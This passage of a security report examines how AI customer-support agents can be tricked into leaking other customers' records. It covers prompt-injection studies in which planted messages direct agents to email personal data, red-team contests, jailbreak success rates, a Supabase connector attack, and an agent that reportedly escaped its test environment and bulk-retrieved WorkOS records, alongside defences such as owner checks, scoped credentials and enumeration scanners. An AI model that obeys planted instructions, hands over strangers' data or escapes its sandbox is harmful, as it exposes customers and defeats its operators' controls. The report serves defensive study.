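Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested a banking assistant in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for attacking agents. The assistant had 11 tools and 16 tasks, such as making payments and summarising statements. The researchers planted a message in the data it read, telling it to email the customer's details to an outsider. The message had four versions, which asked for the account balance and address, the balance and password, all three, or the password alone. They tried every version on every task, giving 64 combinations for each of six models.

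The attack worked about 20% of the time on most models and 40% on Llama 4. Success varied widely with the kind of data requested. A request for a password alone failed on every model except Llama 4, while the version that didn't mention passwords succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked for both a balance and a password, models often gave the balance but withheld the password, explaining that revealing it would be a security risk. Alizadeh and colleagues think this is likely due to safety training.

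The models did not always refuse. When the request was for a password and one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed the password in 3 of the 16 tasks and Llama 4 did so in 2. When the request was for a password and two other items, four of the six models disclosed a password at least once.

This pattern is unhelpful for a shop, whose order records hold addresses and purchases but no passwords. The researchers later added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. Attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average, and more often when the customer's request itself involved looking up account details or handling authorisation, both of which are routine work for a support agent.

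The bank's assistant could leak only the details of the customer it was working for, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model will fetch another customer's record.

### Asking without a trick

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Salesforce researchers Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents refuse requests for confidential information. They filled two Salesforce test systems with synthetic data, 29,101 records for a company that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers, and let the agents search all of it. For each system, the researchers wrote 240 requests that an agent should refuse. A third asked for other customers' private information, such as phone numbers or order details, and the rest asked for internal figures or confidential company knowledge. The requests were direct questions, and another model judged whether the agent had refused.

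With ordinary instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of the requests. Those instructions gave no explicit guidance on confidentiality, so the result shows the models' default behavior in early 2025. The researchers then added guidelines telling the agent to decline requests for sensitive information. The table gives results for five of the models, each answering a single message in the business-to-business system.

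| Model | Refusals, ordinary prompt | Refusals, stricter prompt | Tasks completed, ordinary prompt | Tasks completed, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

The figures seem to only partly support the clear trade-off that Huang and colleagues describe between confidentiality and useful work. Under the stricter prompt, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose the most with no drop in completed tasks, and Llama 4 completed slightly more tasks. The largest loss was in longer conversations, where Gemini 2.0 Flash went from completing 26.1% of tasks to 15.1%. The stricter prompt was also less effective in longer conversations for most models, and GPT-4o mini's refusals dropped to 47.9%.

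The share of requests without a refusal is best read as a ceiling on disclosure, because an agent that failed to refuse may still have leaked nothing. It could have searched the wrong table and found no records, for example, and these agents failed most of their ordinary tasks too. Even so, a shop could hardly rely on a written rule that the best model in the test ignored more than a third of the time.

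### Callers who argue

The simulated customers in *τ-bench* don't try to deceive the agent. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) replaced them with an attacker made of several cooperating models. One picks out the relevant parts of the company's policy, another plans a false story, a third lists facts to withhold, and a fourth talks to the agent. They ran each scenario four times.

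In 20 airline scenarios, the caller wanted something the policy forbade, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. When GPT-4o played both the attacker and the agent, the attacker succeeded in 70% of conversations. A simulated customer who asked for the same thing without any strategy succeeded in 42.5%, so many of the agent's failures didn't depend on a skilled attacker.

The shop scenarios are closer to the customer records problem. The researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate a customer before taking sensitive actions, and gave it a tool for doing so. Across 30 scenarios, GPT-4o broke the rule in 2.5% of conversations and Qwen2.5 in 31.7%. Nakash and colleagues stress that agents can break even such a simple rule. GPT-4o still did far better here than in the airline scenarios, perhaps because a rule to verify customers first leaves less room for argument than fare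 conditions do. Both settings counted forbidden actions, so the results don't directly measure how often agents disclose records.

The researchers also tried three changes to the agent's prompt: telling the model that policy outranks the user, repeating the whole policy before every reply, and repeating only the relevant parts. Repeating only the relevant parts helped most, but after four tries the attacker still succeeded in more than 80% of scenarios, averaged over five agent models. The attacker had full access to the policy, which a real caller may not have.

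### Public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports the results of a month-long contest held in the spring of 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

One scenario closely resembles the invented shop. A medical clerk agent had a tool that accepted the ID of any of 100 patients, but its instructions forbade it to look up anyone except the current user. The contestant had to obtain another patient's record. The organisers show a conversation in which an attacker got the model to break the rule over several messages.

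Across all scenarios about confidential information, contestants succeeded in 7.8% of sessions when they attacked in the chat and 29.8% when they planted text for the agent to read. The contest's overall success rate was lower, at 3.4%, probably because it was measured per attempt and a session could include several attempts.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most models broke nearly all their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one company's model and use it on another's. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

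*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a smaller contest in September 2025 with 217 active players and 11 challenges. Players solved about 74.6% of the data-extraction challenges, compared with 82.5% of those that only required manipulating the model's output. About 98% finished the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last one, which suggests that several defences in a row slow people down. These figures count players who eventually succeeded, so they can't be compared with success rates per attempt.

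### What improved in 2026

All of those models are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate AI agents with planted text. Success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 29.8% from 2025, because that was a rate per session and the scenarios were different.

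Comparisons within one test are safer, and they show a steep fall in attack success. Anthropic had professional attackers plant text in web pages for a browsing agent. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5, released in July 2026. With the safeguards in Anthropic's own software, the rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario were a single independent trial, 129 failed attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

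The most powerful model is not necessarily the safest. In the same browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, but only 0.93% of the time against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.

OpenAI's figures also differ by route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in August 2026, but on 3.77% of indirect ones. The direct attacks came from another OpenAI model, and human attackers might find attacks it missed. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, including over longer interactions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in its change log that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. The same caution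 applies to injection tests.

The two models that Anthropic released in September both had mixed results on tests relevant to customer service. Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection, but Anthropic found that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. However, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared in tests of agents without production safeguards.

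Those findings matter for support agents because a caller can falsely claim that another department has already verified her, much as the user did in the *DTap* test. A model may get much better at ignoring planted text without getting any better at doubting such claims. Most of the 2026 figures come from browser and coding tests, which don't show how today's models would respond to that caller.

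### Filters around the model

Companies can also put a classifier in front of the model to catch injections. Alizadeh and colleagues tried one with GPT-4o in the simulated bank, along with three simpler measures: marking tool outputs as data, repeating the customer's request after each tool call, and limiting the agent to the tools its task required.

On the original 16 tasks, the classifier and the repeated request each cut the attack success rate to zero, and limiting the tools cut it to 3.1%. On all 48 tasks, no defence stopped every attack, and repeating the request was much less effective. The classifier still stopped nearly all attacks but also prevented the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks. A company that had tested only the first 16 tasks might have chosen the repeated request and thought the problem was solved.

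Newer safeguards also help, though how much depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate of single attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. Earlier in the year, it reported that safeguards cut the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% for Opus 4.6 when the model operated a computer through its screen. When attackers adapt to a defence, filters and trained resistance usually make attacks succeed less often and more slowly without ruling out success.

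### One per cent, a hundred times

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed if the attacker repeats it. Suppose an attack on the shop's agent succeeds 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At five seconds per attempt, 100 attempts take a little over eight minutes.

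Independence means that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. Several tests have results for both single and repeated attempts, so we can check this assumption. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
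| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o, airline rules | 70.0% | 4 | 99% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o, shop authentication rule | 2.5% | 4 | 10% | 6.7% |

The formula overestimated the attacker's success every time, probably because the 4.7% average combines easy targets, where the attacker succeeds almost immediately, with hard ones, where all 100 attempts fail. In the airline test, for example, the attacker never succeeded in 3 of the 20 scenarios, and more attempts might not have helped.

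Other factors raise the real risk. People learn from refusals, so a contestant's fiftieth attempt is often better than the first, whereas Nakash and colleagues' attacker didn't adapt between tries. An attacker who has found wording that works can also reuse it, and may then need only one message for each further record. The shop can reduce the risk by ending a session after a few suspicious requests, but a per-session limit does little against someone who can open a new chat each time.

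### How much comes out each time

None of these tests measures how many customers' records a successful attack exposes. The bank study counted an attack as successful if any sensitive item leaked, and all the items belonged to one person. *CRMArena-Pro* counted refusals, and Nakash and colleagues counted forbidden actions. The medical clerk scenario asked for information about one other patient, so a contestant who obtained all 100 records would have done no better than one who obtained a single record.

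This omission could mislead a company deciding which weakness to fix first. Suppose one attack works 10% of the time and yields one record, while another works 1% of the time and yields 40, roughly as many as Zenity got in one email. Over 100 attempts, the first would produce about 10 records and the second about 40. On a benchmark of success rates, the first would look ten times worse.

The number of records leaked depends mostly on the agent's tools, and a benchmark that gives every model the same tools won't show their effect. A test of bulk extraction would have to let the attacker continue after the first success until time ran out or something stopped the attack, then count the distinct customers whose details reached the attacker.

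## How much is solved by limiting what the agent can look up?

The model can't reveal a stranger's order if the shop's software never fetches it. Checking that an order belongs to the customer takes a line or two of ordinary code, and the check works no matter how an attacker manipulates the model. But the shop has to know who is asking, which is hard to establish in a chat window.

### An owner check in the shop

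Suppose the customer logs in and her customer number is 7310. The shop's software stores that number in the session's data, where the model can't change it. When she asks about order 48212, which belongs to someone else, the model requests `get_order` with that number as before. The software adds her customer number and runs this query:

`SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders WHERE order_id = 48212 AND customer_id = 7310`

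No row meets both conditions, so the database returns nothing, and the agent replies that it can't find the order. The agent should give the same answer for an order number that doesn't exist. Otherwise, she could find out which numbers are real by trying them.

The tool must not let the model supply the customer number. Otherwise an attacker could get the model to supply the stranger's number along with the stranger's order, and the two would match. `find_customer` already has this problem, because the model supplies the email address. The shop should replace it with a tool that takes no input and returns the session's own account.

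With this check in place, repeating the attack no longer helps, because a fooled model gets an empty result every time. The attacker would have to find a bug in the shop's code or impersonate another customer.

The alternative to limiting what the agent can look up is to give it a service account and tell it to be careful. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models apply written access rules. Four models received questions about databases, along with a policy listing the tables and columns each user could see, and had to write a query or refuse. On one set of questions, without worked examples, GPT-4o mini let through 29% of the requests it should have refused, and Llama 3.1 let through 42%. A second model call that checked the query against the policy cut these figures to 14% and 12%. On another set, about 35% of GPT-4o mini's refusals were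 of requests that the policy allowed.

These were fairly small models, and current ones would probably do better. But Klisura and colleagues worked out the correct answers with an ordinary program that compared each query with the policy. A shop could check queries with that kind of program instead of a model.

### Credentials that belong to the customer

The owner check limits only one tool, and the service account behind it can still read all 200,000 customers' data. If a programmer adds another tool and forgets the check, that tool can expose other customers' data. Delegated credentials avoid this by giving the agent only the customer's rights. When the customer logs in, the shop's login server issues a token, which other systems accept as proof of her identity. The agent's software presents a token with each request.

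If the agent reuses the customer's token, the order system can't distinguish the customer's requests from the agent's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends an "on-behalf-of" token instead, which names both the customer who gave the authority and the agent using it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a process in which the agent's software sends its own credential and the customer's token to the login server, and receives a new token with the two identities in separate fields. The order system can then apply the customer's limits and log that the agent made the request.

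The agent doesn't need all of a customer's rights. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines an agent as authorized to act only when the user has the right to take the action, the user has delegated that right, and the agent is working within the agreed scope. Suppose a customer can read her orders, change her password and close her account. If she delegates only order questions, the agent can't close her account, even if someone tricks it into trying.

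The token should also stay out of the model's context, since the model could repeat it in a reply like any other text. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials and makes the requests, so the agent never has a password it could reuse or leak.

Delegation limits the damage a planted message can do but doesn't eliminate it. If an outsider plants instructions in a note on this customer's order, the agent could still send the outsider her address, but not any other customer's.

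### Row-level security

The shop can also put the owner check in the database. With row-level security, it attaches a rule to the orders table so that queries return only the current customer's rows. The database applies the rule to every query, even if the programmer forgot to filter by customer. This is particularly useful if the model writes its own queries, because nobody can review those in advance.

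The database still needs to know who the current customer is. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that a database normally receives only the connection's login, not the identity of the person whose request led to the query. If every chat uses the same service account, all customers look like one user, so the shop's code has to pass the current customer's ID, 7310, with each query. Some logins, usually for administration, are also exempt from row-level rules, and in 2025 researchers demonstrated the risk of letting an agent use one.

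General Analysis's demonstration targeted a support system on Supabase, a platform that provides databases to software developers. Supabase also publishes a connector that lets AI assistants query those databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. General Analysis turned on row-level security. According to Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks*, customers could see only their own tickets, while support staff could see tickets assigned to them or their team but had no access to sensitive tables. However, a developer's AI assistant connected with a login called `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security.

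*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker filed a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant. A developer only had to ask the assistant to list the latest tickets. The assistant could then read a private table of access tokens for other services and add the contents to the attacker's ticket as a new message. The tokens were not customer records, but the assistant's login could read every table, so an attacker could have asked for customer records too.

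Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that row-level security had remained "fully enforced", while acknowledging that the connector had run with higher privileges. This is correct but not very reassuring, because the rules exempted the connector's login. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* likewise notes that the attack violated no database permissions. If the assistant had used the support staff's login, the ticket could still have tricked it into querying for the tokens, but the query would have returned nothing.

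Supabase said no customer had reported a leak through the connector. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice was never to connect agents directly to production data, the live data of real customers. Developers can follow that advice when testing an app, but a support agent has to read real orders to answer questions such as where a parcel is.

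Willison pointed to another option, a read-only connection, which would have stopped the assistant from writing the tokens into the ticket. Supabase now recommends this setting by default, though the connector still includes a tool that runs whatever query the model writes. Read-only access would protect the shop less, because its agent can reveal a record in an ordinary chat reply.

Logins with more authority than they need seem to be common. Ma and colleagues examined 254 public programs that connect models to databases through MCP, and found that 81.5% requested more authority than their code appeared to need. Forty-seven requested full administrative rights, although 31 of those only read and added data. The researchers compared set-up instructions with code, so the figures don't show what rights companies granted.

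MAP, the tool that Ma and colleagues built in response, limits each program to reading, writing or administration. It would stop a support agent from deleting the orders table, but not from reading another customer's order. Preventing that requires a rule that limits which rows the agent can read for each customer.

### Fields, row limits and random numbers

The query above returns two fields, the status and the delivery date. Even if the owner check failed, an attacker would learn when a parcel was due but not where it was going or how the buyer had paid. The agent's context would also contain less for a later message to extract. However, the shop needs several narrow tools instead of one broad one. A customer who wants to correct her address, for instance, needs a tool that can show or change it. After extracting three reservations from its travel agent, Tenable similarly advised companies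 to split up their data stores to limit unnecessary exposure.

A limit on rows per query stops one broad search from returning the whole customer list. It doesn't protect an individual customer's record, and an agent can repeat a query, as Tenable's did. A limit of 20 orders per chat would hardly slow an attacker who keeps opening new chats. Looking up 200,000 consecutive order numbers would take 10,000 chats, but the total lookup time would be the same as without the limit.

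A lookup limit works better when it applies to something harder to replace than a chat, such as a verified account. The owner check already restricts customers to their own orders, so the limit matters most for staff logins, which can read many people's records.

Long random order numbers prevent guessing, but they don't help if there is another way to find the record. Embrace The Red's *Protect Your Copilots* gives an example from Copilot Studio, where each chatbot had a long identifier that was practically impossible to guess. Each bot also had a second web address based on its name, and many names followed a simple pattern. The shop would make the same mistake if it used random order numbers but left `find_customer` open to anyone who has a customer's email address.

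### Finding out who is asking

All these rules depend on 7310 being the right person. AppOmni, a security company, found a flaw in how ServiceNow's chat interface identified people. The interface accepted messages from any outside program that presented a secret, which was the same for every company using the product. It then linked the sender to whichever account matched the email address in the message, without asking for a password or a second factor. An attacker who knew the secret and someone's email address could run AI agents with that person's rights, even if that person was an administrator. An owner check would have let the records through, because it would have compared them with the wrong person. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later.

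A shop has a few common ways to verify a customer who hasn't logged in.

| Proof | Who else could supply it | Cost to a genuine customer |
|---|---|---|
| Order number and email address | Anyone who has seen the confirmation email | Finding the order number |
| Personal details, such as birth date and phone number | Relatives, former partners, buyers of leaked data | Remembering which details the shop has |
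| One-time code sent to the address on file | Anyone who can read her messages | A short wait, or failure if she has lost access |

The simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for support agents, verifies a caller's identity by asking for any two of her date of birth, email address, phone number and home address. A full name or user ID is not enough. This would stop a stranger who knew only a name, but a former partner could probably give all four details.

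Another weakness of the bank's procedure is that the agent reads the customer's record and then compares it with the caller's answers, so the private details are in the model's context before the caller has proved who she is. The policy includes an instruction not to leak them. The model wouldn't need that instruction if a tool made the comparison, as in the *VAmoS* benchmark.

One-time codes are better. A random six-digit code gives an attacker three chances in a million if the shop allows three guesses. But a code proves only that someone can read messages at a particular address, so the shop must send it to an address already on the account.

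Attackers used Meta's support agent to take over Instagram accounts. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video released by the hackers showed the agent sending a one-time code to an email address the attacker had just supplied. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, maintains that the support tool worked as intended and attributes the failure to a bug in separate code, which did not check that the address matched the one on the account. If so, better training of the model would not have prevented the takeovers.

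According to the filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April 2026 and was discovered on 31 May, which supports the press reports of about six weeks rather than months. In the Nebraska letter, Meta says its count of affected users in that state is an upper bound, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets.

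Stricter checks take customers' time and lock some of them out. Suppose half of the shop's 50,000 daily sessions require a code, and each code takes a customer 30 seconds. Customers would spend about 208 hours a day on codes. If 2% of them no longer had access to the address on file, 500 people a day would need another way to prove who they are. Attackers will claim to have lost access too, so the second check needs to be about as strong as the first.

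Companies are tempted to make identity checks easier. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security, recovering a locked Instagram account could take up to several weeks, and Meta may have introduced its agent to reduce such delays. The shop can at least do fewer checks by skipping the code for customers who have already logged in and for questions about opening hours or returns.

### Where the lookup rules run out

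Customers who check out as guests have no customer number to compare. Spree's code approved anyone when an order had no owner, whereas a safe default would refuse. The shop can then let guests prove an order is theirs with a verification code sent to the email address on it, though a guest who mistyped that address will have to speak to someone.

The overnight inbox is harder because no customer is present to enter a code. The agent can sort messages by topic without opening any records, but to draft an answer about a parcel it needs to open the order. It could look only at orders under the sender's email address, but senders can forge that address, so an outsider might still bring one customer's details into the agent's context. Whether the outsider receives them depends on where the agent sends its reply.

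Staff assistants often have good reason to read many customers' records. A manager may want every late delivery from the past month, and an owner check would block that request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers a design in which the model writes a program to query the database but never sees the results, so a message planted in a record can't influence it. The paper warns that the person asking could still extract information through the analysis itself, and that there would probably be too many database requests for people to approve each one by hand.

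Many companies may not know which assistants have this kind of access. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports data that Nudge Security collected from its own customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven. These agents often run on the login of the employee who built them, so one made by a sales manager can reach whatever the manager can. The logs show the employee's name, so it is hard to tell later whether the employee or an agent read a record.

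Lookup rules don't stop a thief with stolen credentials, because they treat the thief as the rightful user. One customer's password gives the thief that customer's orders, but a company's access gives far more. In the 2025 breach of Drift, an AI chat tool that many businesses had connected to Salesforce, attackers stole the tokens that Drift's customers had granted it and used them to pull data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems, according to Markovic. Each request with a valid token looks legitimate, so to detect the theft, a company would have to notice how many records were leaving or where they were going.

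## How can tool outputs be scanned for bulk enumeration?

Even a thief with a valid login has trouble hiding how many people's records they extract. An honest customer of the invented shop asks about her own orders and perhaps a relative's, while a thief wants as many strangers' records as possible. The shop can put a scanner between the tools and the model, a small program that counts the customers in each tool output and can intervene before the records enter the model's context.

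In a logged-in customer's chat, the scanner only backs up the owner check, and if another customer's records appear in the tool outputs, the check has a bug. The scanner matters more for guest orders, the overnight inbox and staff searches, where an owner check is not enough.

### From tool output to decision

Suppose an employee asks the agent which parcels to Leeds are late, and a search tool returns 40 orders placed by 38 customers. The scanner takes five steps before the model receives the orders.

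1. It parses the output into fields and values.
2. It finds the customer each record belongs to, usually from a customer number in the record. A guest order has no such number, so the scanner uses the email address.
3. It adds the customers to a list for the session and skips any already there, so it counts 38 people rather than 40 orders. It also updates longer-running totals for the login, the network address and the day.
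4. It compares the counts with the shop's limits.
5. It passes the output, trims it, pauses the session or blocks it.

The first two steps are harder than they look because an old support ticket may quote another customer's address in free text, with no customer number to extract. The safest rule is to hold back any output the scanner can't parse, though some questions will then go unanswered. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes also checking tool outputs for unexpected fields or oversized strings, which can be a sign of planted instructions.

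Trimming removes the records that go over the limit. The trimmed output should include a note that records were removed, or the agent may wrongly tell the employee that only nine parcels are late. Pausing lets an honest person continue after a check, such as entering a code or asking a manager to approve the search. Blocking ends the session.

The limits can fail if the model makes several tool calls at once. If 40 lookups start together and each reads the count before any of them updates it, all 40 pass. The scanner therefore has to count a session's outputs one at a time.

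The shop also has to decide what happens when the scanner is slow. Salesforce's *ApiAnomalyEvent*, the documentation for an alarm on unusual data requests, describes a system that either blocks the user's operation or lets it go ahead if a security policy takes more than three seconds to process. Letting it go ahead keeps the chat running, but it also lets an attacker get past the scanner by overloading it.

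### What to count

| Signal | What it can catch | Honest behaviour that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Rows per call | One broad search that returns the customer list | A manager's report |
| Distinct customers per session | Records fetched one at a time | Someone asking about the whole family's orders |
| Runs of consecutive identifiers | Working through 48212, 48213, 48214 | Warehouse staff checking a batch |
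| Share of failed lookups | Guessing at random order numbers | Typing errors |
| Repeated calls within one turn | One message that asks for a range of records | A customer asking about all her own orders |
| Totals per login, network address and day | Theft spread over many chats | An office whose staff share one address |

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, sells a detector that estimates how many different identifiers each session requests from an interface and compares that number with other sessions on the same interface (*Broken Object Level Authorization vulnerability detection*). A customer normally requests her own card details, while an attacker might request hundreds of people's. According to Cloudflare's *New BOLA Vulnerability Detection for API Shield* (2025), the product reports what an attacker targeted, who the attacker was and how long the attack lasted.

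This kind of detector would probably miss the attack if a shop put it in front of the chat window, because a single message asking for three reservations doesn't look like three lookups. Behind the agent, the detector would record every lookup, but it couldn't separate them by chat if all chats shared a service account. To count lookups per chat, the shop's software has to attach the chat's session number to each tool call.

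*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026) summarises a talk in which Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang of Salesforce's security operations centre described a similar problem. The company's early logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it, so the team could not tell a busy user from an agent under an attacker's control.

Failed lookups are a good sign of guessing, since an attacker who tries random seven-digit order numbers fails 49 times out of 50, while an honest customer may mistype hers once or twice. They become more useful once the shop has an owner check, because then almost every attempt on a stranger's order also comes back empty. An empty output contains no owner to extract, so the scanner also needs to record the tool call and the requested order number.

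None of these signals will catch someone who wants a single record, such as a former partner's new address, because the request is correct in form (InfoQ, 2026).

### Most alarms are false

Choosing the limit involves a trade-off, which we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose the shop has no owner check yet and handles 50,000 sessions a day. In 0.3% of them, or 150 sessions, an honest person touches three or more customers' records, perhaps because a family has several accounts. On the same day, five attackers collect records in bulk.

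If the scanner raises an alarm whenever a session reaches three customers' records, it catches all five attacks but also flags the 150 honest sessions. Only 5 of the 155 alarms, about 3%, are real. At ten minutes per alarm, staff would spend almost 26 hours a day on them. If the scanner blocked these sessions automatically, 150 honest customers a day would lose their chat.

Most of the scanner's alarms are false, even though it passes 99.7% of honest sessions, because honest sessions outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to one. This is the base-rate problem, which affects any search for something rare.

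Raising the limit to ten customers per session leaves few false alarms. Suppose only one honest session a day reaches that limit. If the five attackers also reach it, five of the day's six alarms are real.

An attacker who knows the limit can stop at nine records and open another chat. With 100 chats a day, he collects 900 records without triggering an alarm, and he has the records of all 200,000 customers after about 222 days. He can find the limit without inside information by raising the number of records he requests until the agent cuts him off. Zhang and colleagues treat usage that keeps stopping just under a quota as a sign of slow probing.

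A limit of three would leave him two records per chat, so he would need 450 chats a day to keep the same pace. That is more work, but a program can open chats all day.

### Counting across sessions

The shop therefore has to add up records from different chats. It could count per verified account, and then the attacker would need a new account for every nine records. It could also count per network address, which would catch all 100 chats if they came from one computer. But attackers can rent many addresses, and a strict limit per address would bring back the false alarms because many honest people share one through an office or mobile network.

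The shop can detect the theft even if it can't tell which chats belong together. In the example, about 150 legitimate sessions a day reach three or more customers, and the attacker's 100 chats raise the total to 250. If legitimate sessions are independent of each other, the daily count should usually vary by only about 12 (the square root of 150), so an increase of 100 is more than eight times the usual variation. A single alarm on the daily count would alert the shop, and staff could then look at the sessions that stopped at nine.

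Real numbers vary more than this, especially before Christmas. The attacker can also drop to two records per chat, which makes his sessions hard to distinguish from the many legitimate ones that involve two customers, but he loses most of his speed.

The best evidence on this kind of monitoring comes from a related problem, copying a language model by asking it huge numbers of questions through many accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) simulated such campaigns in real chat traffic. Each campaign used 50 accounts, none of which sent more questions than an ordinary user. Monitors that checked each account separately caught essentially nothing. A monitor that checked for groups of accounts asking about unusually similar things caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks.

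Those campaigns made up a large part of the traffic. When the attacker controlled 2.5% of accounts or fewer, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reasonably free of false alarms. In the shop, 100 chats out of 50,000 are only 0.2%. But Khilar's monitor could use only the topics of people's questions, while the shop can see exactly whose records each session touched, so it may have a better chance of detecting bulk extraction.

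Every monitor tested also had a sharply lower detection rate when Khilar's campaigns grew gradually during the weeks it spent learning what normal traffic looks like. A shop that sets its limits from last month's traffic could likewise treat a theft already under way as normal.

### How many records leave before anyone notices

We can put a ceiling on the loss. If the scanner blocks a session at *L* customers, at most *L* − 1 customers' records reach the model in each chat. If the attacker opens *K* chats a day and nobody notices for *T* days, he gets at most

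*K* × (*L* − 1) × *T* records.

With 100 chats, a limit of ten and 30 days, that is 27,000. The formula assumes that the scanner blocks at once. Many monitoring products only raise an alarm, and the agent keeps handing over records until somebody responds. If it hands over *r* records an hour and the response takes *d* hours, one session loses up to

(*L* − 1) + *r* × *d* records.

The delay in detection can easily matter more than the limit. The Salesforce system that Rittinghouse and Huang described works in batches and takes 12 to 24 hours to detect a problem. In that time, an attacker getting one record every five seconds in a single chat could collect between 8,640 and 17,280 records. An attacker getting 40 records every ten seconds, roughly the yield of Zenity's emails, would have 172,800 after 12 hours, most of the shop's customers. Salesforce plans to score sessions while they run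 and to shut down extreme cases automatically.

A rate limit reduces *r* without requiring anyone to decide who is an attacker. If the shop allowed each session 60 records an hour, a session could leak at most 1,440 records during a day's delay, plus the nine allowed by the limit. The rate limit has to count records rather than tool calls, since one search can return dozens of records. It also has to apply to the day's total for all sessions, or the attacker will open more chats.

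#### The WorkOS breach

WorkOS, which provides login systems to software businesses, lost customer records in October 2026 when it had neither a rate limit nor prompt detection. An outside AI agent found an internal sales tool that WorkOS had left reachable from the internet, and logged in with a weak password-like credential meant for software development. The tool combined data from the company's sales and customer support systems, but the breach did not involve a support agent.

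WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October and the bulk retrieval to 30 October. The company named four failures, including gaps in monitoring and a lack of rate limits, which let the agent send rapid requests. An employee noticed the unusually heavy use of a connected system only after the bulk retrieval had ended.

WorkOS's first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported an attack with an AI-assisted hacking framework and pointed to criminals' use of such tools. Four days later, WorkOS said the agent belonged to a security researcher running benchmark tests and had escaped from its test environment. The researcher came forward and told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared. The records included names, email addresses, phone numbers and excerpts from support discussions.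 WorkOS's account of the impact doesn't give the number of people affected.

An employee spotted the bulk retrieval from usage alone, which is decent evidence that it leaves visible traces. It is weaker evidence that a scanner would have stopped the breach. WorkOS believes the missing controls would have prevented or reduced it, but had not tested them on this tool. A rate limit alone would have slowed the extraction without stopping it. At 100 records an hour, for example, an agent that started on 25 October could still have taken 12,000 in five days.

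#### Why a slower thief can take more

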